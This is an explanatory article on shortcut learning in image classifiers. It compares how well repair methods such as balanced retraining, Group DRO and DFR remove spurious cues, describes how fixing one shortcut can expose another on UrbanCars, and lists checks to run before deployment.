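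The table gives worst-group accuracy before the test, then the points lost when β = 2. The unlearning row averages the results of four methods for making networks forget training data, which Lu and Ji adapted to target the shortcut.

| Training | Birds | Blond hair (gender) | Dogs (indoors or outdoors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.8 / 7.3 | 36.7 / 22.8 | 33.4 / 31.4 |
| Balanced retraining | 50.3 / 3.0 | 80.6 / 2.7 | 77.4 / 2.2 |
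| Group DRO | 64.0 / 8.7 | 82.6 / 23.7 | 85.6 / 10.8 |
| DFR | 81.3 / 9.2 | 81.7 / 24.5 | 86.0 / 11.4 |
| Unlearning | 31.2 / 20.3 | 75.7 / 36.3 | 64.8 / 36.9 |

On the blond-hair task, balanced retraining, Group DRO and DFR all had a worst-group accuracy of 81% to 83%. In the test, that accuracy fell by less than 3 points after balanced retraining but by about 24 points after Group DRO and DFR. The difference was even larger when Lu and Ji added date stamps mainly to pictures of melanomas. DFR's worst-group accuracy then fell by 31.8 points, while that of balanced retraining remained largely stable.

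Linear classifiers detected the irrelevant cue about as well in the corrected networks as in the uncorrected ones, so they could not reveal these differences. This was inevitable for DFR, which changes only the final layer.

A small drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily make a method the best choice. On birds, DFR's worst-group accuracy was still 72.1% after the test, well above the 50.3% that balanced retraining achieved before the test. Balanced retraining may have done so badly because the smallest group had only 56 training images.

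The drop in accuracy can also be misleading. On birds, strengthening the direction that separates the classes lowered worst-group accuracy by 18.0 points on average, slightly more than the 16.5 points for the shortcut direction. But mistakes that matched the shortcut rose by only 2.5 points, compared with 35.5 for the shortcut direction. For Group DRO on dogs, such mistakes became less common during the test, so its 10.8-point drop in accuracy is not good evidence that the shortcut returned.

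Tripling a component is also a severe test. The average drop for blond hair was 32.2 points at β = 2 but only 4.2 at β = 0.25, and real images may never have features as extreme as those at β = 2. A network that passes could still contain a shortcut that this method can't reach. Lu and Ji didn't test input edits, but an input edit leaves the shortcut in the weights by design, so a single missed mark is enough to trigger it.

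### Training on the object alone

Another way to retrain is to show the network which part of each picture matters. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this with pictures of clothes pasted onto photographic backgrounds. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole picture. They compared training that adds pictures of the object alone with training that penalises the network when its heatmaps highlight anything else.

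Adding pictures of the object alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average when the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The heatmap penalties raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of the heatmap on the object by up to 14 points. A better-looking heatmap after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the network has changed what it relies on. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each method using the test images with random shortcuts.

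They also tested each network on the object alone and on the shortcut alone. Reliance on the shortcut fell most clearly for the coloured square and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the label, both of which a mask can remove while leaving the object intact. The colour cast also covers the object, so it remains when the object is shown alone, and the improvement was weaker and less consistent. Being separable from the object thus makes a mark both suitable for an input edit and easier to train away.

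### How fixing one shortcut exposes another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested what happens when a repair targets only one of two shortcuts. They used the UrbanCars dataset, in which the background and a second object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images. One method they tested discards training images until every labelled group is the same size. The table shows this method's percentage accuracy on test images.

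| Cues balanced in training | Usual mixture | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Background | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Object | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Both | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |

Balancing only the object made the accuracy loss from a misleading background 3.9 times as large (60 points instead of 15), and balancing only the background made the loss from a misleading object 3.2 times as large. Balancing both nearly removed the differences but discarded so many images that accuracy on the usual mixture fell to 71.1%.

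In Alavi's model, this can happen even if the network relies on the second cue no more than before. Suppose the car adds 2 to the score for the right answer, and the background and the object each add their weight when they agree with the label and subtract it when they don't. The background has a weight of 3 and the object a weight of 4. When only the object disagrees with the label, the score is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, and the answer is right. Removing the background's influence, which had been cancelling part of the object's effect, lowers the score to 2 − 4 = −2, and the answer becomes wrong.

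When both cues mislead, the same repair raises the score from 2 − 3 − 4 = −5 to −2. In this model, removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, even if accuracy falls in other groups. Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs. Making the background uninformative raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark misled. The explanation depends only on losing a helpful cue, so it should also apply to input and internal edits that leave the weights unchanged.

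Li and colleagues report the same effect for ImageNet's carton watermarks, but the evidence is weaker. A watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points in an ordinary ResNet-50, and by 36 points after training to reduce reliance on texture or background. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures of cartons, so the difference is three pictures. Their method trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and combines the layers' outputs. In UrbanCars, it kept every loss below 6 points without needing labels for the cues, although someone still had to know which cues to alter.

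### Checks before use

The repair should be tested on marks with wording, colours, sizes and positions that were not used to develop it, because a repair that recognises only familiar wording would miss a new watermark that still affects the network. Li and colleagues put a watermark containing the Chinese word for "shortcut" on every ImageNet validation picture. Although the wording differed from that of the watermarks in the training pictures, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Some of that loss may come from the watermark covering the object. But the average probability of "carton" rose from 0.07% to 7.63%, so the network was also using the unfamiliar watermark as evidence for that class.

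The unmarked images used to measure the harm a repair causes should come from where the classifier will be used, because a new camera or scanner can cause false alarms that never occurred during development.

Accuracy should be reported separately for every combination of class and known cues. Two classes and two cues, each present or absent, make eight groups, and worst-group accuracy alone would not show the kind of loss that occurred in the bird photographs. The number of images in each group also matters, because a classifier that gets all 20 images in a group right could still have a true error rate as high as 14% there.

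Other known cues need their own tests, both individually and together. When Alavi trained networks on pictures with eight redundant marks, changing one mark rarely changed the answer because the other seven outweighed it. In three of five trials, a test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts, while a test that measured changes in the logits found all eight marks.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that such tests mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, not that it uses relevant evidence. Swapping the object itself, as in the test that replaces a land bird with a water bird, checks more directly whether the model uses that evidence.
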